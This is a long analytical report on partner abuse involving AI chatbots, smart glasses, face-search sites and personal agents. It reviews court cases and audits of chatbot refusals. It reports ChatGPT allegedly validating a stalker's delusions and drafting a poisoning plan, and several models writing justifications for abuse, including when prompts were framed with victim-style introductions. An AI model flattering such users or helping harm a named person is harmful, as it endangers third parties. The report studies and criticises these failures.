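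On 13 November, Doe wrote to OpenAI herself. She gave the man's name and email address, called him her "ex-boyfriend and stalker", described the reports and asked for a permanent ban. She said that ChatGPT let him produce far more material than he could have written alone, and that the official-sounding documents strengthened his delusions. She quoted a score of 31.2 out of 120 from one report, which is again 26%. OpenAI replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was reviewing the information. She says she heard nothing more.

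Doe's notice to OpenAI is the strongest part of her case against the company, because it doesn't depend on what ChatGPT told the man or what he believed. A vengeful ex could send a false notice to get someone banned, but OpenAI could have looked at the man's account instead of taking Doe's word for it.

The harassment then got worse, according to the complaint. On 31 December he left a voicemail threatening to physically harm her. Later that day he allegedly had ChatGPT encode a menacing message about her disappearance, which he sent to her and her family. On 6 January 2026 he texted, "Who is going to kill you?" Doe obtained an emergency protective order and twice considered suicide.

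### Conflicting dates and the April order

The complaint is inconsistent about several dates. Its headings give the account's return as both one day and two days after the ban, and the emails support one day. Her lawyers also describe 13 November as "nearly two months" after the return, but it was about eleven weeks.

A more important conflict concerns a chat titled "Violence list expansion". In the opening pages, the lawyers allege that in August an OpenAI employee reviewed an account containing this chat and still restored access. But Doe knows about the chat only from a screenshot the man sent her around 25 September, and the lawyers later cite it as evidence that he became more dangerous *after* OpenAI restored the account. The screenshot can't show that the chat existed in August, and the emails the lawyers quote don't show who reviewed the account or what that person read.

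The two sides also differ on when OpenAI suspended the man again. The complaint, dated 9 April 2026, alleges that OpenAI still hadn't suspended him. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. The date may be right, since Doe's lawyers soon acknowledged that OpenAI had agreed to a suspension. But if OpenAI had answered her notice in November, it is hard to see how it first learned of the situation in April.

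Police arrested the man in January, and prosecutors brought four felony charges against him, which accused him of making bomb threats and of assault with a deadly weapon. He also faced a separate warrant for misdemeanour harassment and stalking. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but on 8 April it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him there. When Doe sued, the man was about to be released and the charges hadn't gone to trial.

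In the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), a request for an emergency order, Doe asked the court to block the man's access to ChatGPT and to make OpenAI check that he had not opened new accounts, tell her if he tried to regain access, and notify other potential victims named in his chats. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May. According to Bloomberg Government, he also told the company to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April, which could settle much of what the complaint leaves open. He did not decide in that order whether OpenAI was liable.

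OpenAI objected that cutting someone off from ChatGPT for every purpose could violate the right to free speech. Volokh partly shares this concern, mainly because the user was not a party to the case and had no chance to speak. Volokh accepts that OpenAI could close the account on its own initiative, and that an emergency order might be justified if a court had found that the user had committed a crime and was seriously unwell. The objection had little practical effect, since OpenAI had already suspended the account.

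### Chatbots that impersonated a woman

James Florence, a 37-year-old from Plymouth, Massachusetts, pleaded guilty in April 2025 to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material. A federal judge sentenced him to nine years in prison that July. *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025) describes more than a dozen victims, whom he knew as friends, relatives or acquaintances. Prosecutors do not describe any of them as an ex-partner.

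Florence took photographs from women's online accounts, altered them to look sexual, and posted them with the women's personal details. He also programmed at least three chatbots with one victim's name, image and other information. The chatbots held sexual conversations with strangers on several platforms and told them how to contact or find her. He posted another victim's home address himself, with invented sexual preferences and an invitation to visit her for sex.

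These chatbots answered strangers in the woman's name while Florence was asleep or at work, which a fake profile alone can't do. Each stranger might reasonably have thought she wanted to hear from him. The prosecutors do not name the platforms or describe what those companies knew.

Florence's harassment began as early as 2008, so the chatbots must have been a late addition. He used 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms, hacked into personal accounts and impersonated women on social media. The nine-year sentence covers all of this and the child abuse material, and the press release doesn't indicate how much the chatbots added to it. Many of his victims still get threatening messages from strangers who saw what he posted.

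### Brett Dadig and the missing chatbot

Brett Dadig pursued women he met mostly at gyms, in Pittsburgh and in other states. He turned up uninvited at their homes and workplaces, followed them, posted their photographs and private information, and talked about them on his podcast. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, and on 21 October 2026 a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026). The federal case involved 11 victims, two of whom had protection orders that police say he violated.

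Harrison Dupré writes in *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her* that ChatGPT reinforced Dadig's "violent and misogynistic delusions," and credits Rolling Stone for the details. WPXI's report on the sentence does not mention ChatGPT. Dadig may well have had conversations like this with ChatGPT. His plea and sentence establish what he did to the women, but they don't show that he would have left them alone if the chatbot had disagreed with him.

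Dadig's statements suggest that he didn't need much persuading. He described himself as a "happy-go-lucky guy" and then said, "This chaos continues to find me." Someone who already sees himself as innocent is likely to describe events to a chatbot that way too.

### A user whom OpenAI reported

OpenAI did much more to protect the ex-girlfriend of Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida. Zhou began writing to ChatGPT about her in March 2026, a few weeks after their six-month relationship ended. Over about two months, he described plans to kidnap and kill her, then kill himself. OpenAI made an emergency disclosure to the FBI, which passed it to the local sheriff's office in May.

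*Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports, from court records, that detectives compared the chats with anonymous messages the woman had received and saved, and found details that pointed to Zhou. He pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill or injure, and unlawful use of a communication device. The judge withheld adjudication, so Zhou avoided a formal conviction, and gave him eight years of probation, including two with a GPS ankle monitor. Colton dates the plea to 13 August, while *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* (Lopez, 2026) dates it to 12 August.

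The woman approved the agreement, according to Lopez, who cites the Palm Beach Post. She had not gone to the police herself. She was frightened, but she still had feelings for Zhou and hoped his behaviour would not get worse. Without OpenAI's report, there might have been no investigation unless he attacked her. His lawyer attributed his actions to "a very difficult mental health episode". The sheriff's detectives considered him a credible threat.

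Lopez writes that Zhou used ChatGPT to "orchestrate" the crimes, but the quoted messages are all Zhou's. In them, he tells the chatbot his plans. Without its replies, it is unclear whether the chatbot helped him, tried to calm him down or urged him to get help, so "confidant" may describe its role better than "planner".

It is also unclear how quickly OpenAI acted. Zhou's messages spanned two months, but the most alarming ones may have come near the end. If OpenAI detected them in March and waited until May to act, his ex-girlfriend was in danger for weeks without knowing how serious it was.

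Zhou stated an intention to kill, which a system looking for violence should be able to detect. The reports on Doe contained scores and pseudo-clinical accusations, which such a system could easily mistake for a psychology essay. This may partly explain why OpenAI treated the two men so differently, though Doe's own notice should have alerted OpenAI anyway. The timing may also matter, since OpenAI reported Zhou about a month after Doe sued.

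### A wife's alleged plan to poison her husband

In November 2026, James Gates of Charlotte, North Carolina, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his estranged wife try to poison him. He had fallen violently ill in the summer of 2025. According to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*, he found a handwritten note that September listing substances and doses, some of them marked "lethal". The note began with reminders to clear her conversations and log out of ChatGPT.

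Police searched the couple's home and digital records and found evidence that the wife had used ChatGPT to research lethal drug combinations. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder and food contamination but dropped both charges in April 2026. 100.7 RDU's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) reports that prosecutors could not prove an "overt act" because nobody had preserved enough physical evidence or medical documentation.

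There is some evidence that she asked about poisons, but no court has found that she gave her husband any. Gates also alleges that ChatGPT's answers led her to try to poison him, which he would have to show as well. Like Doe's case, this one concerns GPT-4o, according to Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him*.

Gates's lawyers argue that ChatGPT had by then become an "echo chamber" for her. She had used it for work and household questions before asking it about her marriage, and it allegedly fed a delusion that her husband was spying on her and planned to leave her and her children with nothing. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, ChatGPT then allegedly wrote her a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it.

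Her alleged questions also show how hard it can be to handle a dual-use request. She presented at least some of them as self-protection, telling ChatGPT that her husband might poison *her*. When she asked whether a poison would show up in an autopsy, it allegedly replied that she was asking "for exactly the right reason", although it could not verify her reason. Someone who fears being poisoned needs to know how to get medical help and contact the police, and has much less use for advice on how a killer might avoid detection. ChatGPT could have explained how to get help without giving information about detection.

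OpenAI told reporters that it had banned the user and given information to the police for their investigation. Daily Pioneer and 100.7 RDU don't report when it took either step. If it acted only after the police got involved, its own systems missed months of conversations about killing a named person. In other pending cases, OpenAI and its competitors have argued that chatbot output is protected speech and that product liability law doesn't apply to it, and have denied direct responsibility for users' crimes.

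### How the AI's role differs between the cases

The table shows how each case stood in the latest reports above, what the AI did or allegedly did, and how the company responded.

| Case | Legal status | Role of the AI | What the company knew and did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doe | Lawsuit; temporary order in April 2026, with liability undecided | Author of the reports; allegedly also validated his beliefs | OpenAI banned and restored the account in August 2025, answered Doe's notice in November and suspended the account in April 2026 |
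| Florence | Guilty plea; nine years in prison | Impersonated a victim | Prosecutors did not name the platforms |
| Dadig | Guilty plea; nearly four years in prison | Validated his beliefs, according to press reports | Unclear |
| Zhou | Guilty plea; eight years of probation without a formal conviction | Received his plans; its replies are unclear | OpenAI alerted the FBI, and police had the chats by May 2026 |
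| Gates | Lawsuit filed in November 2026; prosecutors dropped the charges against his wife | Allegedly validated her fears and wrote a plan | OpenAI banned her and gave police information, at an unclear date |

Investigators can most easily prove that an AI wrote or impersonated something, because they can examine the documents or chatbots. Validation is harder to prove, and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues offer limited help because their participants were not stalkers and had at most one conversation with the chatbot. To show that ChatGPT made Doe's ex-boyfriend more dangerous, her lawyers would need his chats in chronological order and some idea of what he believed before he started using it.

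Different safeguards would have helped in each case. A less flattering model might have refused to score Doe, but it wouldn't have helped the woman Florence impersonated, because he didn't need a chatbot to agree with him. The platforms could have helped her by noticing that a sexual character had a real person's name and contact details. Zhou's ex-girlfriend benefited because someone at OpenAI acted on his messages, regardless of how ChatGPT had replied.

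Doe, by contrast, had to find out for herself that the chats were about her, and she could do so only because her ex-boyfriend kept sending her the results. Most third parties would not have known about such chats and so could not have reported them.

### Why the cases cannot give a rate

There are more cases than these five. Harrison Dupré writes that by February 2026 Futurism had identified at least ten in which ChatGPT or another chatbot fed a user's fixation on another person, resulting in domestic abuse, harassment or stalking. The law firm C.A. Goldberg, PLLC describes them as cases in which AI "inspired" people to commit violence, sexual abuse and stalking. That is a stronger claim than saying a chatbot fed a fixation that may already have existed, and the firm has a reason to make it because it is looking into such cases against AI companies.

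Futurism had found ten cases, which is not an estimate of how many exist. Adding the five court cases could count some people twice. Dadig's indictment, for example, came two months before Futurism's report, so the ten may already include that case. Headlines can also inflate the numbers. Tom's Guide calls the Gates case the "10th homicide" that people have accused ChatGPT of abetting, although Gates is alive and suing. *Invisible No More*, a report by academics at Durham and Swansea universities, distinguishes four types of abuse, but this classification can't show how common each type is.

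Calculating a rate would require knowing how many people use chatbots and how many of them do so to harass a partner or ex. Most such harassment probably never reaches a court, and even Zhou's ex-girlfriend did not report him. But chats leave a written record that a conversation with a friend doesn't, so among equally dangerous harassers, those who confide in ChatGPT may be more likely to get caught. These two biases work in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

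Some overlap between chatbot use and stalking would also occur by chance. Pew's survey figures imply that about half of American adults use chatbots. If stalkers use them at the same rate, about half of stalkers would be chatbot users even if chatbots had no effect on their behavior.

None of the five cases shows what would have happened without AI. Florence's case comes closest, because he harassed women for years before he could have used such chatbots, and he would probably have continued without them. Doe's ex-boyfriend might have become delusional anyway, though it's hard to believe he would have written dozens of long reports with scores and citations by hand. Without ChatGPT, Zhou's ex-girlfriend might have been less safe, because Zhou could still have threatened her from anonymous numbers, but OpenAI would have had nothing to report.

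Researchers could start with a random sample of stalking cases, chosen without regard to AI, and check how many of the accused had used a chatbot and what for. They could then compare the chatbot users with other accused stalkers whose histories were similar before the chatbot use began. AI companies could publish how many complaints they get from people who are not their users, how long they take to answer, and how often they uphold the complaint.

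## Devices and apps used to watch or record a partner

The people in the court cases above mostly used chatbots to write about someone or to confide plans. Other products can film a person, find their dating profile or search their messages. Reporters and researchers have documented many men filming strangers with smart glasses, but there is much less evidence of people using such products on a partner, even though they have more opportunity to do so.

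### Why a partner is harder to guard against than a stranger

Engineers mostly design passwords, screen locks and login alerts to keep out strangers, such as thieves. A partner may know the phone's passcode, may have set up the phone, and sleeps near it. If a husband logs in to his wife's email from the family laptop, the email company may see nothing unusual.

Partners also have plausible reasons for watching. A woman would be alarmed if a stranger asked to follow her location, but a boyfriend who asks may sincerely want to know that she got home safely. A camera in the hallway may be there to guard against burglars. She can't always tell whether the innocent reason is the real one, and a company that sees only the settings has even less information.

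It is also harder to refuse a partner than a stranger. A woman who changes a password her husband knows may have to explain why, which could be dangerous if he is violent. Women filmed by strangers often find out because the video is online, whereas a husband who records his wife's phone calls can keep the recordings to himself. Reported cases therefore probably undercount surveillance by partners more than surveillance by strangers.

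### Smart glasses

Meta has about 76% of the world market for smart glasses, according to CIVICUS LENS's *PRIVACY RIGHTS* (2026). Its Ray-Ban models look much like ordinary glasses, but they take photos, record video and let the wearer talk to an AI assistant.

The most systematic evidence of smart glasses being misused is a study of 350 public Instagram videos, posted between 2023 and 2026, in which men approach women uninvited. The University of Sydney's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026) reports that researchers classified about 60% of interactions in a subset of covert videos as potential harassment. In around 43% of the videos analysed, women also faced abusive comments online, some of which revealed their personal details. Fortune (2026) gives the 60% as a share of all the videos, but the university's description is probably correct.

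These figures don't measure how often people who own the glasses harass anyone, because the researchers searched for hashtags and keywords popular with pickup artists and kept videos that looked staged, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women* (2026). They also found that harassment tended to be more severe when the filming was more covert. This may be because hiding the camera emboldens men, or because men who plan to behave badly take more trouble to hide it.

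Toluwa Omitowoju didn't know a man had secretly filmed her until friends, and people she hadn't talked to in years, sent her the video. In CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses*, she said it had probably been viewed more than 200,000 times. Instagram head Adam Mosseri promised in July 2026 to remove harassing videos of this kind, but 404 Media still found pages of them almost a month later.

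In Tech Times UK's *Woman's Date Secretly Filmed Their Night With Meta Glasses* (2026), Courtney McAnuff says that a man secretly filmed their date and shared it online. This is one person's account, and the man was not yet her partner, but it shows that the practice isn't limited to men who approach women in the street.

None of these reports describes someone using the glasses to record a partner at home. Doing so would be easy, since few people would find it strange for a husband to wear his glasses at dinner.

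### What the recording light does and doesn't cover

A white light on the front of Meta's glasses blinks while they take a photo or record a video, and it has no off switch. According to Meta (2026), the camera stops working if someone covers the light, and a new update also disables the camera if someone has tampered with or destroyed the light. Tom's Guide's *Less pervert-y?* describes a further update for people who cover the light after they start recording.

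These changes make covert filming harder, but Meta has had to keep adding them because people find new ways around the light. In a House of Commons debate in November 2026, the MP Anna Sabine said that "ghost Meta" shops were offering to remove the light. It is unclear whether these altered glasses can still record after the updates.

An intact recording light only helps someone who sees it, knows what it means and feels able to object. In Hansard's *Violence against Women and Girls* (2026), Sabine quoted a teacher's complaint that a girl filmed in public has to approach the man and ask him to stop. A wife may be asleep when the light is on, or she may know what it means and be afraid to ask her partner to stop.

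Meta says the light on its glasses comes on for photos and videos "for your gallery", but does not promise that it will come on whenever the AI is processing sound or images, according to Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions*. The article also cites a Financial Times report about an internal prototype of "super sensing" glasses, which would collect audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds, possibly with the light off. The wearer could then ask the AI what someone had said earlier in the day.

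Meta has not announced plans to sell such glasses. If it sold them, one partner could come to every argument with a searchable record of what the other had said, including remarks she did not know were being recorded. That record might settle some honest disagreements about who promised what. It would also let a controlling partner check the other's account of every conversation.

### Face recognition in glasses

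Meta has worked on a face-recognition feature for its smart glasses, which it calls NameTag internally. In February 2026, after the New York Times reported the plan, the privacy group EPIC (2026) urged American regulators to block it. In June, WIRED found code for the feature in the glasses' phone app. Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, reports that the code had been there since January, could convert faces into biometric signatures and store the ones it didn't recognise, and was removed by Meta a day after WIRED's discovery. Meta denied that the timing was related to the discovery.

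*Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that the face-recognition feature did not appear to be switched on for ordinary users. Meta said it was still only exploring the technology. But two Harvard students showed in 2024 that the idea works, according to Biometric Update. They connected the glasses to a public face-search service and got back names, addresses and phone numbers. Meta responded that the same software could work with almost any camera. That is true, but people are more likely to notice a stranger pointing a phone at them than one wearing camera glasses.

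A jealous husband might use software to identify a man his wife was talking to outside her office, which would expose that man to him as well as her. Several of the tactics on Buss's list target the rival, and the husband would need to know who the rival is to use them.

### Sites that search dating profiles by face

Tinder doesn't let users search for a particular person, but several companies sell such searches. An early one, OopsBusted, offered to scan Tinder, Bumble and Hinge for a face, according to *Facial recognition on Tinder is stalkerware*, by the privacy group S.T.O.P. Cheaterbuster, formerly called Swipe Buster, charges about $20 a month. It and a similar service, CheatEye, advertise themselves mainly as a way to find out whether a partner is cheating.

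The best test of these claims is *Viral ‘Cheater Buster’ Sites Use Facial Recognition* (Cox, 2025), a 404 Media investigation. 404 Media gave Cheaterbuster photos of two consenting people. The site returned the first person's Tinder profile as its top result and the second person's slightly further down. It also showed roughly where each had recently used the app, which for one of them was the part of Brooklyn where they lived.

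404 Media reported test results for one site and two people, both of whom had profiles to find. The Hustle's *Catch-a-cheater apps vs. anti-facial recognition tech* summarizes these results as showing that such apps are accurate. But the test couldn't measure how often the site produces a convincing match for someone who has no profile, which is what a faithful partner would want to know.

The site always returns some wrong matches, because it lists several people and at most one of them is the person in the photo. In the second test, at least one wrong person ranked above the right one. Someone searching for a partner would normally notice that the face is wrong. A mistake is harder to notice when the photo is small or old, or when someone has made a fake profile from the partner's own pictures. James Florence's victims, for example, had no control over the accounts he made in their names.

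A partner accused because of a false match has no good way to disprove the accusation. He can hand over his phone, but if Tinder isn't on it, his accuser may just think he deleted the app. The lookalike is harmed too, because a stranger has seen their profile and approximate location.

Even a correct match doesn't prove infidelity. The Hustle notes that the apps give no context for why a profile exists, and people forget to delete old ones. A recent location, if accurate, makes a forgotten profile less likely. Finding no profile doesn't rule out infidelity either, because a person who is cheating may use a different app or none.

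It is unclear how many people use these sites on a partner. Videos promoting Cheaterbuster have spread widely on TikTok and Instagram, but Cox found that the company pays creators $9.99 for each subscriber they bring in. One campaign listed a budget of $1 million, with more than $750,000 already spent. The couples in the videos may be actors, so the videos are weak evidence of actual use. The spending suggests that the company probably has paying customers, but they could be anyone from worried spouses to stalkers.

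Eva Galperin, who directs cybersecurity at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told 404 Media that an app like this is "an excellent tool for stalkers". The investigation did not identify anyone whom a stalker had found through the app, but the location feature still seems hard to justify. Someone who only wants to know whether a boyfriend is on Tinder doesn't need it, and it could endanger a woman who has moved away from a violent ex by revealing her new neighbourhood.

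### Assistants asked whether a partner is lying

People can also export months of messages and ask an assistant whether their partner is lying or having an affair, but it is unclear how many do this. In the surveys and couples' accounts above, people gave chatbots messages from a partner or a match, apparently mostly to get advice.

None of the studies of relationship advice described above measured how well an assistant can judge someone's honesty or fidelity from their messages. To test this, researchers would need messages from many people whose honesty or fidelity they could establish some other way, and would have to withhold that information from the model. As Jane Doe's integrity scores show, a convincing analysis is not necessarily accurate.

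Even a fairly accurate assistant could accuse many innocent people. Suppose that 100 people submit a partner's messages, that 10 of the partners are cheating, and that the assistant correctly classifies 80% of the cheaters and 80% of the faithful partners. It would flag 8 cheaters and 18 faithful partners, so about 70% of its accusations would be false. If half of the partners were cheating, only 20% would be false. People who submit messages may have better grounds for suspicion than most, but neither they nor the assistant can tell which rate of cheating applies to them.

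The way people ask an assistant to check a partner's messages makes its answer less reliable. A man who writes "find the lies in these messages" has told the assistant what he expects, and a sycophantic assistant may agree with him. He also chooses which messages to include, and a joke that both partners understood may look like a confession out of context.

An assistant is more useful for things the user can check. For example, it might point out that a man's girlfriend wrote on Tuesday that she was working late, then wrote on Friday that she had spent Tuesday night at her sister's. He can read both messages himself, and she can explain them. But even if the assistant is right, the search is surveillance if she didn't agree to it, and it also exposes what her sister and friends wrote to her.

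### Home cameras, speakers and robots

In a shared home, one person usually sets up the camera, speaker or thermostat and holds the main account. That person can often view the device's history, control it remotely and decide who else gets access. The other partner may not be able to see what the device has stored or who has looked at those records.

It is normal for one partner to hold the account for a home's devices, and in most homes this probably reflects only who enjoys setting up gadgets. It becomes a problem when the account holder is controlling or when the couple separates. A man who moves out may keep his login to the cameras in a house where his wife and children still live. He doesn't have to break into anything, so stronger account security would only protect his access. His wife would need a way to see who has access and to remove him, and if the account is in his name, the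 company might reasonably hesitate to let her.

Few people have the patience to watch a week of hallway footage, but AI software that can describe and search video could let someone ask what time a partner came home each night and whether anyone was with her. A household robot, which appeared in the jealousy experiments only as a possible rival, can also carry its cameras and microphones from room to room. None of the five court cases above centered on a home device, so they don't show how often partners use such devices this way.

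### Personal agents

Users can connect personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse to email and other accounts, and the agents can then act through those accounts. A partner with the login could therefore see much more than old chats.

Some people already read their partner's chats, as Lindsey Hall and Claire did. If Claire's boyfriend had used an AI agent, she might also have been able to ask it for a summary of his email, his weekend plans or the people he wrote to most, without searching for them herself. A more hostile partner might use the agent to send messages in his name or cancel his appointments, and the records might show only that his own agent had done it.

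Someone could also use their own AI agent to monitor a partner, without anyone else's password. Couples share calendars, bank accounts and shopping accounts for ordinary reasons. If a husband connects a joint account to his agent and asks it to report anything unusual, it may alert him within minutes when his wife buys a train ticket or pays a divorce lawyer. He could find both payments on the bank statement, but he would have to look, and she might already have left by the time he did.

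None of the court cases or couples' accounts above involves abuse through a personal agent. That is only weak reassurance, because Dots and Muse are new, and a person whose partner used one against them might notice only that the partner seemed unusually well informed.

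## Tests of what chatbots do when asked to act against a partner

Some researchers have tested chatbots by sending them requests that an abusive partner might send and reading every answer. Others have sent chatbots the questions that victims ask.

### An audit of six chatbots

Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, tested whether six AI systems would write justifications for abuse. Each prompt described how the user had mistreated a woman by means of technology, and asked for a short text in the user's voice explaining why this was justified. The prompts varied in four ways:

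- The woman was a wife or live-in partner, a long-term partner, an ex, someone the user was dating or pursuing, or a stranger.
- The user had shared intimate images of her, tracked or monitored her, kept sending her sexual messages, or threatened her.
- She had never consented, had consented only in other circumstances, had withdrawn her consent, or had never made her wishes clear.
- She had gone quiet, said she was uncomfortable, told the user to stop, or taken action such as blocking the user or seeing a lawyer.

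These details combine into 320 scenarios. The researchers wrote each scenario in five slightly different wordings, so every system received 1,600 prompts, each in a new conversation. They ran the audit on 21 December 2025. They counted justifications that came with a warning as non-refusals, because the user can delete the warning.

| System | Refused | Complied with a warning | Complied without a warning | Refusal rate |
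|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 2512 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 3 | 3 | 1,594 | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 6 | 5 | 1,589 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 13 | 1,573 | 0.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 1,458 | 68 | 74 | 91.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,546 | 43 | 11 | 96.6% |

Four of the systems wrote almost everything the researchers asked for. Lyu and colleagues point out that a user refused by one chatbot can try another, so the strict chatbots do little to protect a partner from a user who is even slightly persistent.

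The table isn't a ranking of companies, because Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Small are lighter, cheaper models, and their makers' larger ones might have refused more. Refusal isn't always the right response to this kind of request, since a novelist or someone who trains counsellors may need examples of an abuser's excuses, but these prompts included no such reason.

### Wives and strangers

ChatGPT and Claude refused often enough for the researchers to study what their failures to refuse had in common. The table shows how many of the 320 prompts about each relationship were not refused.

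| The woman was | ChatGPT 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A wife or live-in partner | 49 (15.3%) | 30 (9.4%) |
| A long-term partner | 61 (19.1%) | 13 (4.1%) |
| An ex | 7 (2.2%) | 7 (2.2%) |
| Someone the user was dating or pursuing | 14 (4.4%) | 3 (0.9%) |
| A stranger | 11 (3.4%) | 1 (0.3%) |

Both systems failed most often when the woman was the user's current partner, but ChatGPT was no more willing to justify abusing an ex than abusing a stranger.

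Claude's failures mostly involved monitoring. Of its 54 responses that weren't refusals, 37 justified tracking a woman or watching her accounts, including all 11 that gave no warning. Lyu and colleagues suggest that Claude doesn't associate monitoring with violence. This is plausible because many couples agree to share their locations and people often explain monitoring as concern. ChatGPT's failures were more spread out, with 48 involving monitoring, 49 sexual messages, 35 threats and 10 intimate images.

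Claude usually added a warning. A typical answer with a warning first called the behaviour wrong or possibly illegal, then discussed care and openness in committed relationships, but still ended with the justification.

When the woman had blocked the user, reported the user or seen a lawyer, Claude complied only once in 400 prompts, compared with 29 times when she had gone quiet. The paper describes a decline for ChatGPT from 20.5% to 9.0% between the same two conditions, but the full counts didn't fall steadily. ChatGPT complied 82 times when the woman had gone quiet, 15 times when she had said she was uncomfortable, 9 times when she had told the user to stop, and 36 times when she had blocked the user, reported the user or seen a lawyer. Almost all of those 36 involved a wife or long-term partner. One possible reason is that mentioning lawyers makes the prompt look like an ordinary request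 for help in a marital dispute, but the audit didn't test this.

To isolate the effect of the relationship, the researchers then created 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in how they referred to the woman. One version used a label such as "my wife" or "my girlfriend of ten years", and the other a label such as "a stranger" or "an acquaintance from work". With the partner label, ChatGPT produced 4.4 times as many non-refusals and Claude 10.8 times as many. The other four systems complied with nearly everything under both labels, so the test could not measure the label's effect on them.

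Lyu and colleagues call this pattern the "Domestic Unprotected Zone", borrowing the idea from the legal scholar Elizabeth Schneider, who argued in 1991 that treating the home as private had shielded violence there from outside intervention. The comparison describes the pattern well but doesn't explain it. One possible explanation, close to one in the paper, is that "my wife" appears mostly in harmless text, so a model trained on that text has more trouble distinguishing harmful requests about a wife from harmless ones. "Unprotected" is too strong a word for ChatGPT and Claude, since even ChatGPT refused about 81% of prompts about long-term partners.

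### A legal notice placed before the request

The researchers also added a short notice before one prompt for each of the 320 scenarios. The notice cited the European Union's 2024 directive on violence against women and stated that text supporting or excusing digital abuse would count as harmful. With the notice, the six systems refused 1,918 of 1,920 prompts. Mistral, which had refused nothing before, refused all 320.

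This shows that the permissive systems could refuse. It is weaker evidence that such a notice would be a good safeguard, because the notice was almost an instruction and the systems were supposed to refuse every prompt in the test. A system that refused everything after reading the notice would have scored perfectly. The researchers did not report testing the notice on harmless requests, such as a woman asking for help replying to her husband's threats.

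They recommend that companies automatically add legal context in narrowly defined high-risk areas. But a company would first need a way to detect requests in these areas, and a system that could do this reliably might not need the added context.

Criticising an answer afterwards had no lasting effect. When the researchers told a system that its text was harmful, it always agreed. But when they sent the same prompts in new conversations that day, Claude again complied with 52 of the 54 it had originally complied with, and ChatGPT with 137 of 142. A week later the figures were 54 and 140. This is to be expected, since these systems don't learn from a correction in one conversation. The partner also wouldn't be in the conversation to object.

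### How much the audit proves

All of the prompts asked for written justifications rather than practical help with surveillance, such as how to get into a partner's phone. A model may well excuse monitoring but refuse to explain how to do it. A justification can still do harm if it convinces the user, or if the user sends it to a partner who is starting to object. But most people can come up with an excuse without a chatbot, whereas many would need help to install spyware.

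The researchers drew the matched pairs mainly from scenarios in which systems had already failed. This made differences easier to detect, but the pairs can't be used to estimate how often failures happen. The original 1,600 prompts, which provide a fairer comparison, also show an effect of the relationship, so it isn't just a result of how the researchers chose the pairs. ChatGPT complied about five times as often in prompts about current partners as in those about strangers (17.2% against 3.4%), and Claude about 21 times as often (6.7% against 0.3%).

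The size of the effect is much less certain, especially for Claude, which complied only once when the woman was a stranger. If it had complied two more times, its ratio would have fallen from 21 to about 7. The paper estimates that the odds of a non-refusal were 37 times higher for wives than for strangers, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 275. It reports the 4.4-fold and 10.8-fold increases without the numbers of pairs behind them, so readers can't judge how precise they are. The five wordings of each scenario are also nearly identical, so the 1,600 prompts provide less information than 1,600 separate situations would.

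Claude and ChatGPT may have failed more often than the audit found. A computer classifier labelled about 85% of all answers. Two people checked every ChatGPT and Claude answer flagged as a non-refusal, but people checked only some of the supposed refusals. If 1% of Claude's 1,546 refusals contained a usable justification, its failures would rise from 54 to about 69.

In the audit, every victim was a woman, every prompt was in English, and no conversation was long enough for the user to overcome refusals by persisting. The researchers used the programming interface without any extra instructions, and a chatbot's public app can behave differently, as Klem and Peters found with flattery. Companies have also released newer models since then. The audit is good evidence that a relationship label could weaken safeguards in late 2025, but whether it still does is unknown.

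### The study behind a headline about stalkers

In *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts*, Mehrotra (October 2026) warned that manipulative prompts could help stalkers spy on their victims. The article is probably based on *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, by Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), because its keywords include the four systems in that study, which are ChatGPT, Claude, Ruth and "Animee" (presumably the chatbot Aimee). NYU's *AI advice in the real world* lists the study as a runner-up for an award at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference.

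Prakash and colleagues mainly studied advice to victims. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Ruth and Aimee, two chatbots for people who have been abused. While collecting questions from Reddit, Quora and earlier research, they found some that seemed to come from abusers, such as people looking for spyware. Their final set of 193 questions included 54 of these.

To get answers suited to victims, the researchers introduced each question by describing the user as a victim of abuse or giving the chatbot other reassurance, for example that the user was safe. With these introductions, all four chatbots gave answers that could help an abuser, and Ruth and Aimee each answered two-thirds of the abusers' questions. That seems to mean four of only six questions, because the researchers evaluated these two chatbots on 49 questions, 43 of which came from victims. The paper gives no comparable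 figures for GPT-4o and Claude.

The researchers didn't report how the chatbots answered the same questions without the introduction. It's therefore unclear whether the introduction tricked the chatbots, as the term "manipulative prompts" suggests, or whether they would have answered anyway.

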